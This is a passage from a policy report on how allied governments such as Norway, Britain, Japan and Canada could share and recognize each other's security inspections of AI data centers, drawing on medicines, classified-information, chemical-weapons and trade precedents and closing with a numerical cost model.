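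The FDA did not certify the EU's central bodies until August 2017, five years after the law passed. Schwartz presumes the agency had been unwilling or unable to do so earlier. By July 2023 it had certified the national governments of all EU countries. Allied governments that want to share data-center reports should expect similar certification work after their parliaments pass the necessary laws.

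In return, the European Commission's health department and the European Medicines Agency signed a commitment, which the FDA publishes. If someone requests an FDA report under the EU's law on public access to documents, the two bodies will invoke that law's exceptions in good faith to refuse. If a court or parliament demands a report, they will promptly tell the FDA unless this would harm the proceedings. They may pass trade secrets to a national authority only if that authority has its own arrangement with the FDA. In October 2017 the FDA gave a similar commitment to Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate.

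The European promise applies only where exceptions in EU law allow it, and the EU's Court of Justice decides how far those exceptions extend. The text also creates no legal rights or obligations. Its force comes mainly from the warning that public disclosure could seriously jeopardize further cooperation.

For data centers, the third condition would be the hardest to meet. European regulators can ask to inspect an American factory that sells medicines in Europe, but Japan has no law under which it could demand security records from a data center in Norway. If Norway copied the American provision, Japan would have to pass such a law, or the two governments would have to write that power into their agreement.

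The fourth condition, which limits reports to civil regulatory use, matters more for data centers than for medicines. Allies sometimes spy on each other, and a list of a site's weak points would help an intelligence agency as much as a regulator. The condition would bar Japan's regulator from passing the report to Japanese intelligence, though Norway would have trouble detecting a violation.

### Agreements on classified information

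Norway could also classify the most sensitive parts of its reports. Allied governments already have agreements on handling each other's classified information, and many cover security clearances. A *personnel security clearance* is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. A *facility security clearance* is a government's decision that a company can protect such information at a particular site.

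A new agreement of this kind between Canada and South Korea took effect on June 12, 2026 (Canada Treaty Series, *Agreement between the Government of Canada and the Government of the Republic*, 2026). Suppose Canada wants a Korean company to repair a military radar, and the company needs secret drawings to do it.

1. Canada's security authority, part of the government's procurement department, asks its counterpart in the Korean defense ministry whether the company's site and staff have valid clearances.
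2. The Korean authority replies within five working days. If the company has no suitable clearance, the authority assesses whether to grant one.
3. Once the Korean authority has confirmed that the company meets the requirements, Canada may award the contract and send the drawings. Korea must protect them at least as well as its own secrets of the same level.
4. Korea makes sure that the company's site receives periodic inspections. If it suspends or withdraws the clearance, it promptly tells Canada.
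5. If the drawings may have leaked, Korea informs Canada immediately, investigates, and reports what it found and how it will prevent a repetition.

This process does not require Korea to send Canada an inspection report. Canada accepts a yes or no from Korea on whether a building there meets Korean security requirements. This is already mutual recognition of site inspections, and probably the closest working precedent for data centers. Canada's agreement with Portugal, also in the Canada Treaty Series (2026), defines a facility clearance in nearly the same words, so allies could begin with language they already use.

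Two features make such a short answer acceptable. Canada and Korea may agree to visit each other to evaluate how well the security requirements work, so neither has to take the other's system entirely on trust. Canada can also decline to send the drawings if it has doubts. A recognizing state has less control over a data center, because companies choose what they store there.

The Korean agreement covers only military and defense information, so a report on a commercial data center would probably fall outside it. Canada's agreement with Japan, in force since January 15, 2026, is broader. The *Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan* (Canada Treaty Series, 2026) includes a Japanese category for important economic-security information, which is equivalent to Canada's "Confidential" level. The receiving government must also respect any trade secrets in the information.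 The agreement might cover a Canadian report on a frontier compute facility if Canada classified the report.

Both agreements govern how a partner handles secrets it has received, but neither requires a government to send anything. The duty to share inspection reports would therefore have to come from the recognition agreement.

Both agreements also bar the receiving government from passing information to a third country without written consent. If the four governments relied on pairwise agreements, they would need six, and Canada and Japan still could not discuss a Norwegian report with each other until Norway allowed it. Norway could solve this by consenting in advance to sharing among all three partners.

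If Norway classified a whole report, Japanese bank supervisors without clearances couldn't read it, and neither could many of the operator's own technicians, who have to repair the faults it describes. So Norway should classify only what a thief could use, such as details of faults the operator hasn't fixed yet.

### Three ways to share a report

The governments can choose how much of a report leaves Norway. They could exchange full reports, as the EU and the FDA now do, or exchange redacted reports and let partners view the evidence in Norway. They could also send only a pass-or-fail certificate, similar to the yes-or-no answer Canada receives from Korea.

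| What Norway provides | What Japan can verify | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | How the inspectors worked, what they found, and whether the evidence supports their conclusion | Every partner's archive becomes a target for thieves |
| Redacted report, with the evidence open to viewing in Norway | The number and seriousness of the faults and, during a visit, the evidence behind any blacked-out passage | Visits take time, and Norway decides what to black out |
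| Pass-or-fail certificate | That Norway issued it, which site and checks it covers, and whether it is still valid | Japan can't tell how close the site came to failing |

Suppose Norway finds the eleven stale passes but still approves the site. The full report would show Japanese officials that all eleven belonged to the operator's former staff, and they might ask whether the inspectors had also checked passes held by the cleaning company. The redacted report would give the number of passes and describe the method, but the officials would have to go to Norway to see the names and doors. The certificate would not mention the passes.

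The European experience with the FDA's reports shows that redaction alone isn't enough. Letting visiting officials read blacked-out passages makes up for much of the lost information, if the officials choose which passages to read. Suppose a report has 40 blacked-out passages, and the evidence in 5 of them doesn't support the finding. Officials who read 8 passages at random have about a 69 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 5. They could do this at the inspectorate's office without entering the data center, and take home their conclusions but no copies.

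Such visits have to happen quickly. Under the Canada–Korea agreement, a government normally requests a visit at least 30 working days (six weeks) ahead. By the earlier estimate, a finding about passes is reliable for about five weeks, so the officials would arrive after it had expired. The agreement's rules on recurring visits let named people return to a site during a classified contract without new written permission. Norway could avoid the delay in a similar way by approving two or three officials from each partner for a year at a time.

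Redacted reports with viewing rights seem the best default for paper reviews of routine sites. Certificates would be enough for the bank and the insurer, which mainly need to know whether they may keep their models at the site. Britain has a stronger case for seeing the full text of the parts about its developer's weights, because it may have to decide whether training can begin.

### What visitors may see: managed access

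Documents can't settle every question, so foreign inspectors will sometimes have to enter the data hall. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes a way to protect secrets during such visits. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state may request a "challenge" inspection of another, and that inspectors may have to enter military bases or commercial chemical plants that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

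The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts who can serve as an inspector. Its secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and each state has 30 days to say whether it accepts them, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. Only inspectors specially designated for the purpose may carry out challenge inspections, according to the same site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

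At the site, the inspected state may use *managed access*, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals in question. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them or, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a room. When inspectors want a photograph, the state's representatives take it.

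A state that uses managed access to limit what inspectors see must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

For a data center, Norway and its partners could agree beforehand what each question requires.

| Question | What the operator may hide | How inspectors still get an answer |
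|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips here? | Tenants' names and screens | Inspectors choose racks at random and read the serial numbers |
| Do former employees have working passes? | Employees' names | Inspectors compare staff numbers, then see the full records for a few of their choice |
| Can data leave the weight-storage machines only slowly? | The rest of the network settings | Inspectors time the transfer of a dummy file |
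| Can one person copy the weights alone? | The weights and the developer's code | One employee tries to copy a dummy file with the same protections |
| Does a closed room contain undeclared chips? | The equipment in the room | One inspector looks in from the door, and another reads the room's power meter |

Norwegian inspectors would normally have wider access than this, and the limits would apply to foreign members of a joint team. If the operator refused to show something and offered no alternative, the team should record the question as unanswered rather than as a pass.

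Managed access works best for narrow questions. A laboratory instrument can test a sample for a nerve agent without identifying anything else in it. But a specialist looking for any way to steal the weights doesn't know in advance which cable or setting will matter, and a cover may hide the one that does. Foreign inspectors could therefore do the fixed checks under managed access, and Norwegian or jointly approved specialists could do the penetration tests with full access.

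The method also has a limited record. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the rules for protecting secrets have not been tested by a real accusation of cheating. Supporters can point to trial inspections and to the many routine visits under the Convention. Inspectors visit a number of declared industrial sites worldwide each year to check what governments have reported, according to guidance for companies from DESNZ, Britain's energy department.

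Technical methods might eventually let inspectors settle some questions without being shown anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about what it was computing.

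### The trade-secret objection

Companies may still not believe that these measures will protect them, and they have stopped an inspection scheme before. In the 1990s, members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, began negotiating a protocol to add them. PhRMA, the US pharmaceutical industry's trade association, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their production methods or take a sample of a valuable microorganism, which a competitor could then grow. They also worried that the public would associate any inspected company with germ warfare.

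The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, citing risks to confidential business information and national security, and doubts that the inspections would catch violators. Industry resistance was therefore only part of the explanation. The main US chemical trade association had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also opened its members' plants to international inspectors. So industries don't always resist inspections, and how early negotiators consult them may affect whether they do.

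The biotechnology companies' fear applies well to AI, because a thief who copies a microorganism or model weights has the product itself without the years of work behind it. In the Center for Biosimilars' discussion of FDA reports, a speaker says that nobody can take back a trade secret once it is out.

However, inspectors can do their work without handling the weights. None of the fixed checks requires them to connect a device to the machines that store weights, so the governments could ban visitors' phones, laptops and storage devices from the room where those machines are kept. Inspectors can also leave the design of the cooling system or the chip network out of the report, because it is irrelevant to most findings. The objection is strongest for weaknesses that take months to repair, such as a badly placed wall, because inspectors have to report them and a thief could use them before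 they are fixed.

Information about a data center is also valuable to investors. The FDA notes that its unpublished information can move a company's share price within seconds, and it forbids employees to use it for private gain or to tip off others. A report that a large data center had failed its inspection could have the same effect, so officials reading these reports would need similar rules.

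The usual reply to companies worried about their secrets is that mutual recognition exposes them less than separate inspections by each government, because fewer outsiders enter the building. Before the FDA and the EU began to accept each other's reports in 2017, they sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

That reply is right about visits but weaker about access to the report. Suppose each of the four governments sends five inspectors to the Norwegian site, and ten more officials in each government read its inspectors' report. Sixty people then learn the site's weak points. If only Norway inspects, but ten officials in each of the four governments read the full report, the number falls to 45. The operator receives a quarter as many visits, but three quarters as many people learn the weak points, and four governments still hold a report that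 hackers could steal.

With a redacted report and two approved viewers from each partner, 21 people would see the sensitive details, and only Norway would store them. With certificates alone, 15 people would see them. So the reply to the industry depends largely on how the governments share the report.

It also depends on how many inspections the operator would otherwise face. An operator that expects four has good reason to prefer one, but most operators today expect none. For them even 15 people would be an increase, so the governments will probably have to make inspection compulsory or offer something in return, as the US program did with faster chip deliveries.

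## Choosing the form of the agreement and writing its clauses

Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada could use at least seven kinds of arrangement for their rules on inspections and reports, from a decision Japan makes alone to a shared inspectorate with its own staff. These arrangements differ in how much trust, common regulation and new law they require.

| Form | Trust | Common rules | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
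| One-sided reliance | Low, because Japan can stop at any time | None | Usually none |
| Bilateral agreement | High, in one partner | An agreed list of checks | Powers to inspect and to share reports |
| Multilateral arrangement | High, in every inspecting member | One list for everybody | The same powers in every inspecting member |
| Single audit for several regulators | Moderate, because each regulator still decides | A shared core with national supplements | Permission for each regulator to use the audit |
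| Standing joint team | Moderate, because each government has people on it | Shared methods | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| Common inspectorate | High, in a new institution | One rulebook | A treaty that gives the institution its own right of entry |
| Certification of whole states | High, in a partner's entire system | Minimum standards for regulators | Trade rules that favor certified states |

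### Arrangements that leave inspections to each state

Japan could rely on Norwegian inspection reports without a formal agreement, as long as it had access to them. Britain's medicines regulator does something similar. Since January 2024 it has used approvals from certain foreign regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan, to speed up its own decisions, without requiring them to do the same. But without an agreement, Norway would have no obligations to Japan, so it wouldn't have to warn Japan if the inspectors later found that a report was wrong.

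A bilateral agreement can create such duties, and the two governments can fit it to their own legal systems. But ten governments would need 45 of these agreements to cover every pair. A multilateral arrangement like the CCRA replaces them with one text, which is harder to change because each new member may object.

Governments can also use different forms for different subjects. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible joint work of UK AISI and the EU's AI Office into four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. It places mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration, the closest level, but recommends separate work where evaluators need sensitive information or deep access to a model. By the same reasoning, Japan could recognize Norway's chip counts but receive only a summary of its penetration tests.

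### One inspection for several governments

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of medical-device factories through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, fully operational since 2017. An auditor checks the factory against an international quality standard and the extra requirements of each participating country where the company sells. Each regulator then makes its own decision. Canada requires this audit for all but its lowest-risk devices, while the FDA generally accepts it in place of a routine inspection.

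The program requires less trust than full recognition because each regulator still makes its own decision. Japan and Canada already know how it works. Companies pay private organizations to audit them, so the regulators assess and monitor those organizations. For data centers, the Norwegian inspectorate could use the same checklist structure without the private auditors.

A standing joint team would give inspectors more experience. In the euro area, teams from the European Central Bank and national authorities have supervised the largest banks since 2014, and a team's leader normally comes from a different country than the bank. If each of the four governments had one frontier compute facility that was inspected once a year, each national team would do one inspection a year, while a joint team of twelve, with three people from each government, would do four. Norway's parliament would have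 to give the nine foreign members a right of entry, and all twelve would need security clearances that the four governments accept.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has a common inspectorate. Under its 1957 treaty, the European Commission employs inspectors who verify that operators use nuclear material as declared. They may enter any place that holds the material, read the records and question the staff. If an operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice. The treaty exempts material meant for defense from these inspections.

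A common inspectorate would largely solve the problem of a lenient host state, but Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada share no court and would have to create most of the necessary institutions themselves. Leaving such a system is also burdensome. When Britain left Euratom, it had to expand its national nuclear regulator to take over the inspections in 2021.

Belfield proposes working toward international inspections in stages, through joint model tests, common safeguards and remote monitoring, and thinks the most likely members are US allies, without China. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency took about thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model text for inspections.

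### Certifying states instead of sites

Governments could also judge each other's whole regulatory system. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or projects. It would check whether a state had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. The standards might require a license for any data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states could refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified states and to sell chips to those states. They could also make these refusals a condition of certification, so a state that traded freely with uncertified states would lose its certificate.

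The proposal borrows from three bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how states oversee aviation, and the International Maritime Organization does the same for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses whether a state's authorities achieve eleven outcomes in practice and publishes lists of states with weak systems.

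Through its International Aviation Safety Assessment program, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long assessed whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. It can restrict a country's airlines if the authority falls short, but it does not rate the airlines themselves. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Even well-run airlines were restricted because of their government's failings, which gave them a reason to demand better oversight.

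Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This suggests that pressure on whole states can change their laws, but it doesn't show that money laundering declined.

Certifying states rather than individual facilities helps protect secrets, because the international body examines the national regulator and only the regulator deals with companies. But a state's certification is less useful to a Japanese bank that wants to know whether a particular Norwegian data hall is secure. Allies can examine each frontier compute facility because there are so few. A rating of the whole state would work better as an entry test for a partner's inspectorate.

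Trager and colleagues also consider a "club" of aligned countries, which could start faster and share information more freely but would have less legitimacy with outsiders. A small multilateral arrangement of this kind is probably best for the four governments, with a joint team for the sites that hold the most dangerous models. Japan could rely on Norwegian reports while negotiations continue.

### Eight clauses

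A short agreement with technical annexes could contain the following clauses. The wording is a suggestion, and the numbers are open to negotiation.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | This agreement covers the checks in Annex A at the sites in Annex B. It excludes halls reserved for defense or intelligence work. |
| Findings | Each party shall accept the facts that another party's inspectors record in these checks. It alone decides what follows from them under its own law. |
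| Right to inspect | A party may inspect a site itself if it gives specific reasons in writing. The host state shall admit its inspectors within ten working days. |
| Urgent alerts | A party that learns of a fault through which someone could copy model weights shall tell the others within 24 hours. |
| Reassessment | The parties shall reassess each inspectorate every three years, and within six months of a serious missed fault. |
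| Joint committee | The committee may amend the annexes. An amendment takes effect after 30 days unless a party objects. |
| Suspension | A party may at once suspend recognition of one inspectorate or one check. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the party renews it with reasons. |
| Accession | Any state may apply to accept findings, to produce them, or both. The parties shall judge it by the published criteria in Annex C. |

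**Scope and exclusions.** Without a clear limit, Japan might have to accept everything in a Norwegian report, including an opinion on whether a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes UK AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" of safety, so the annex should leave such opinions out. The CCRA has a useful rule for examinations that go beyond its limit. According to BSI, members recognize the results up to that limit instead of rejecting the whole certificate.

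**Findings without enforcement decisions.** Under this clause, which follows the US-EU medicines annex, each state accepts the others' inspection findings but decides for itself how to respond. If Japan also had to accept Norway's response, it could not protect a Japanese bank from a fault that Norway tolerated. The parties must also decide whether a recognizing state may use a finding to punish a company. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the AI Office is a regulator, while UK AISI is not a regulator and handles companies' proprietary information. Developers might tell UK AISI less if it could pass their information to an office that can fine them.

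**The right to inspect anyway.** Both sides of the medicines agreement kept the right to carry out their own inspections in exceptional cases. Trager and colleagues cite a stricter arrangement, the International Electrotechnical Commission's testing systems, which forbid duplicate tests so that countries can't make the process more onerous or political. A complete ban on repeat inspections would be risky for data centers, because Japan could not investigate a report it had good reason to doubt. But if any party could inspect without giving a reason, the operator might soon face four inspections again.

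**Urgent alerts.** Under the medical-device program, auditors must notify the regulators within five working days if they find fraud, a threat to public health or a fault of the most serious grade. That is too slow for a fault that leaves a model's weights exposed. Without any deadline, Japan might not learn of such a fault until the next annual report.

A reassessment clause would help address the risk that an inspectorate could earn recognition and then lose its best people to AI companies. The 1998 *U.S. - EC MRA Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices Annex* required "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance" before recognition began. Its replacement, USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, states that an assessment "includes a reassessment".

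The agreement should let a joint committee update the list of checks. If every new test needed a treaty, inspectors might spend years using a method that intruders already knew how to defeat. The 1998 US-EU agreement lets a joint committee amend its annexes, and in 2017 the committee replaced the entire medicines annex this way, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. A 2026 decision text from the Council of the EU uses the same method to extend medicines recognition between the EU and Canada to active ingredients, with no further EU procedure. Parliaments may object to giving officials such freedom, so the committee should not be able to change the definition of what the parties recognize.

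**Suspension.** If a government can only accept everything or leave, it will put up with a weak inspectorate for too long. Under the 1998 agreement, either side may end a single sector's annex on six months' notice. Suspension can also be partial, as the FDA's recognition of Malta is. Japan could stop accepting Norway's network tests but continue to accept its chip counts. The suspension could take effect immediately, as it did in 2015 when Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had departed from there crashed.

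**Accession.** According to its Digital Security Authority, Cyprus joined the CCRA in July 2025 as a member that accepts certificates but does not issue them. A similar route would suit governments with no frontier compute facility. If the agreement did not publish a route for joining, outsiders would suspect members of protecting their own data-center industries, and trade law might support their complaint.

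### Who can bind whom

These clauses are only useful if the people who sign them can deliver what they promise. Only the EU can negotiate binding trade agreements for its members, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security. An agreement on data-center security would involve both trade and national security, so Japan might need signatures from the EU and from the member states that host the sites.

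Responsibility for inspections can also pass to another body after governments sign the agreement. When the EU took over cybersecurity certification, Eurosmart urged member states to uphold the CCRA until the EU had an equivalent agreement with foreign partners. An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens if a new authority takes over an inspectorate's work.

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA). Under a protocol to the EEA agreement, the EU negotiates product-recognition agreements on the understanding that its partners will conclude parallel ones with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The protocol was written for goods, so Norway could not count on it for inspections of buildings.

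In the United States, federal treaties override state law. Under the Constitution, states may not make treaties and need Congress's consent for compacts with foreign powers. But the courts have left some room for cooperation. In 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's challenge to California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. A state that required audits of AI developers could perhaps exchange reports with Norway, but it couldn't make promises on behalf of BIS. In Canada, a federal treaty doesn't by itself change provincial law, so the federal government would need either its own legal basis for the inspections or the provinces' help.

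A non-binding memorandum avoids some of these difficulties. Agencies can sign one quickly, and the CCRA has operated for decades without legal force. But a memorandum can't give a Canadian inspector the right to enter a Norwegian building or override a secrecy law. By contrast, the State Department published the 2017 medicines annex in its treaties series, according to the catalog entry for *Trade and investment* (U.S. Department of State, 2017). The four governments could use a memorandum for procedures if each parliament first passed a law on entry, secrecy and the use of foreign findings.

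### What Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act's provision on foreign assessment bodies would not help much with data centers. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may be authorized to do the work of a "notified body" (an organization that assesses AI systems under the Act). The foreign body must meet the same requirements as an EU body or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

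These bodies carry out only conformity assessments under the Act. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* explains, this means checking whether high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, meet the Act's requirements. A British body with this authorization could assess such a system for the European market, but it would gain no right to inspect a data center or certify the protection of model weights. An AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data center might be high-risk, but the assessment would cover the alarm system, not the building's security.

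Article 39 is still a useful precedent because it lets the EU accept foreign assessors without requiring identical rules for them. The EU would need new legislation to do the same for data-center inspectors.

### Can allies recognize only each other?

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) normally requires a member to treat services from all other members equally well. Article VII makes an exception that lets a government recognize licenses or certificates from some countries and not others. The parties to a recognition agreement must give other interested members "adequate opportunity" to negotiate to join it or to reach a comparable agreement. If Japan recognized Norwegian certificates without such an agreement, it would have to let South Korea show that Korean certificates deserved the same treatment.

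This doesn't oblige the four governments to admit every applicant. *How Does It Feel to Be on Your Own* describes the provision as a right for outsiders to show that their situation is comparable. The four could reject a state whose inspectors had no right of entry or whose government couldn't protect secrets. But they may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade. They must also notify the WTO early enough for others to express interest before the negotiations become substantive.

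Article VII of GATS concerns the authorization, licensing or certification of service suppliers. An operator that rents out computers probably counts as a service supplier, but it is less clear whether a developer that runs a data center only for itself does. The article would matter less if Japan only read Norwegian reports and no license depended on them. GATS exempts government purchasing from its general equal-treatment rule, but the exemption does not mention Article VII.

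The security exception is narrower than governments might expect. It lets them withhold information they consider vital to their security, so Norway needn't show its reports to an unsuccessful applicant. For other measures, it covers nuclear materials, services that supply the military, and action in wartime or another international emergency. A commercial data center doesn't automatically fit any of these. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia examined the equivalent clause for goods and held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Choosing members by published criteria would therefore be easier for the four governments to defend than simply listing their allies.

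### Starting with or without the United States

An American company operates the Norwegian site and probably gets its chips from an American supplier, so the US government can keep its own checks whatever the four governments agree. Under the November 2026 rule, those checks are mostly questions about customers.

Suppose the United States later required its own security inspections. Without recognition, the operator would face five inspections, one from each of the four governments and one from the United States. If the four governments recognized Norway's inspection, the operator would face two. American participation would reduce that to one, so the four could achieve three quarters of the possible reduction by themselves.

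Trager and colleagues warn that a leading state's own checks could make a shared certificate less valuable. The two may be able to coexist, as they do in aviation, where the FAA rates foreign authorities that ICAO also audits. But the FAA bases its ratings on ICAO's standards, and no similar standard exists for AI data centers.

The allies have good reasons to wait for Washington. Many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States, and the British developer may store a second copy of its weights in Virginia. Even a perfect inspection in Norway would not protect that copy. The United States could also attach a different security standard to future chip exports, and the operator would probably put its chip supplier's requirements ahead of the allies'. The four allies might then have to rewrite a site profile they had spent years on.

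But waiting has already proved unreliable. BIS abolished its data-center program about two years after opening it, and governments that had designed their inspections around it would have had to start again. The United States also has no inspectorate with a general duty to check the security of AI data centers, so for now the allies would have few American findings to recognize. Norwegian law governs entry to the Norwegian site, and Norway can change that law without American help.

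The allies have some leverage over chips too. Belfield points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips also depends on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These countries could jointly make secure data centers a condition of supply, although a dispute with Washington over this would hurt all of them.

The four governments would do better to start without the United States but make it easy for it to join later. They could design their customer records to include what BIS asks suppliers to collect, so that an operator would prepare one file instead of two. They could also invite American officials to observe inspections. American participation could sensibly begin with chip counts, because BIS already sends officials abroad to confirm where exported goods are. The United States could then join as Cyprus joined the CCRA, by accepting other members' findings before producing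 any of its own.

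## Running a pilot: a worked example with numbers

Governments can test recognition in a pilot before they sign a full agreement. Suppose Australia and South Korea join Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada. The six states have 20 large AI data centers between them, three or four each, and every state wants assurance about all 20 once a year. All numbers in this example are invented unless a source is given.

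Twenty is a plausible number. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI data centers in November 2026, most of them in the United States. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, but many are not AI data centers. The Norwegian site also has a real counterpart. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's data includes a 42-megawatt site in Norway where the American company CoreWeave has about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

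### What inspections and trust cost

If each of the six states inspects every site, they carry out 6 × 20 = 120 inspections a year. With full recognition, they carry out 20, or 100 fewer. In the earlier example, a full inspection took five inspectors 20 working days, or 100 days of work. At 220 working days a year, 120 inspections would need about 55 full-time inspectors, and 20 would need about nine. Finding experienced inspectors may be harder than funding them. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the vacancy rate among FDA investigators who inspect drug factories rose from 9 to 16 percent between November 2021 and June 2024, which led to fewer inspections.

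The states also have to spend staff time assessing each other's inspectorates. If each state assesses the other five, they need 6 × 5 = 30 assessments, but if a shared team assesses all six inspectorates, they need only 6. At the FDA's 1999 estimate of seven staff-years per assessment, separate assessments would take 210 staff-years and shared ones 42. Avoiding 100 inspections a year saves about 45 staff-years, so the states would recover the time spent on separate assessments after about four and a half years, and on shared ones after 11 months.

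The draft agreement requires a new assessment every three years. If each takes as much work as the first, separate assessments would use 70 staff-years annually, more than recognition saves. A shared team would use 14, leaving a net saving of 31.

The saving of 100 inspections is also an upper limit, because governments rarely inspect everything they could. GAO estimated that the FDA inspected 11 percent of the foreign factories on its priority list in fiscal year 2009. If the six states inspected all their own sites but only 11 percent of the foreign ones, they would do about 31 inspections a year, and recognition would save only 11 of them. Even the shared assessments would then take more than eight years to recover their cost, without counting reassessments. The main benefit would be wider coverage, since each state would have evidence on all 20 sites instead of about five.

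Narrow recognition also reduces the saving. If the states recognize only the simple checks, which take 4 of the 20 days, avoiding 100 sets of them saves about nine staff-years a year, less than the 14 that a shared team would need for reassessments. The states would have to make the assessments as narrow as the recognition, or accept a net loss of staff time in the first years in order to move to deeper recognition later.

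### When to accept a partner's result

Suppose Norway reports no serious fault at one of its sites, and Japan is considering whether to send its own team. The second visit prevents a loss only if the site has a serious fault, the Norwegians missed it and the Japanese would find it. Japan needs five numbers:

- *c*, the cost of the second inspection
- *p*, the chance that the site has a serious fault
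- *a*, the chance that the first inspection finds such a fault
- *b*, the chance that the second inspection finds a fault that the first one missed
- *L*, the loss to expect if nobody finds the fault

The chance that the second visit reveals a missed fault is *p*(1 − *a*)*b*, so its expected benefit is *p*(1 − *a*)*bL*. Japan should accept Norway's result when the visit costs more than that:

*c* > *p*(1 − *a*)*bL*

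With *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, one in 100 second inspections finds a serious fault that Norway missed. If each inspection costs $0.5 million, Japan spends $50 million for every such fault, so second inspections are worthwhile only if *L* is more than $50 million. If Norway's inspectors find 95 percent of serious faults instead of 80 percent, only one in 400 second inspections finds anything new, and the break-even loss rises to $200 million.

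Inspection costs in other fields suggest that $0.5 million is a cautious figure for *c*. According to Food Processing's *GAO Releases a Critical Assessment of FDA's Ability to Inspect*, the FDA spent about $28,600 to inspect a high-risk American food facility in 2024, and a routine visit takes one to four days. GAO's *Drug Safety* reports that the FDA spent about $10 million on 333 foreign drug inspections in fiscal year 2007, or about $30,000 each. More recent foreign visits cost about $93,000 each. A data-center team would stay longer and might include specialists who try to break in, so anything from $0.1 million to $1 million seems possible.

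Even if both teams are equally good, *b* should be lower than *a*, because it concerns only faults that one competent team has already missed, and these tend to be harder to find. Foreign inspectors also work under worse conditions. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) notes that the FDA has announced visits abroad up to 12 weeks ahead, which gives factories time to fix or hide problems. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2019) found that FDA inspectors often depended on translators supplied by the factory. A Japanese team in Norway could face both difficulties.

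The table shows how much the break-even loss depends on these guesses.

| Situation | *c* ($ million) | *p* | *a* | *b* | Break-even loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Better first inspectorate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Second team sees only what the operator shows it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 125 |
| Site with few serious faults | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 250 |
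| Five-day recheck of selected features | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21 |

The five-day recheck finds fewer faults than a full inspection, but it costs so much less that it is worthwhile at a lower loss.

### How large the loss could be

Most faults never lead to a theft, so *L* is the cost of a theft multiplied by the chance that a missed fault leads to one. If a theft would cost $10 billion and the chance is 1 percent, *L* is $100 million. Japan should then send a team if Norway's inspectors find 80 percent of serious faults, and accept the report if they find 95 percent.

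Nobody knows what the theft of a frontier model's weights would cost, but the price of the equipment used to train them gives some idea of their value. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment. If that equipment lasts four years, a three-month training run on a one-gigawatt site uses up about $1.6 billion of it, not counting electricity, salaries and failed experiments. The CoreWeave site in Norway is far smaller, but a theft there could still cause a loss of this size, because a developer could store weights there that it had trained elsewhere.

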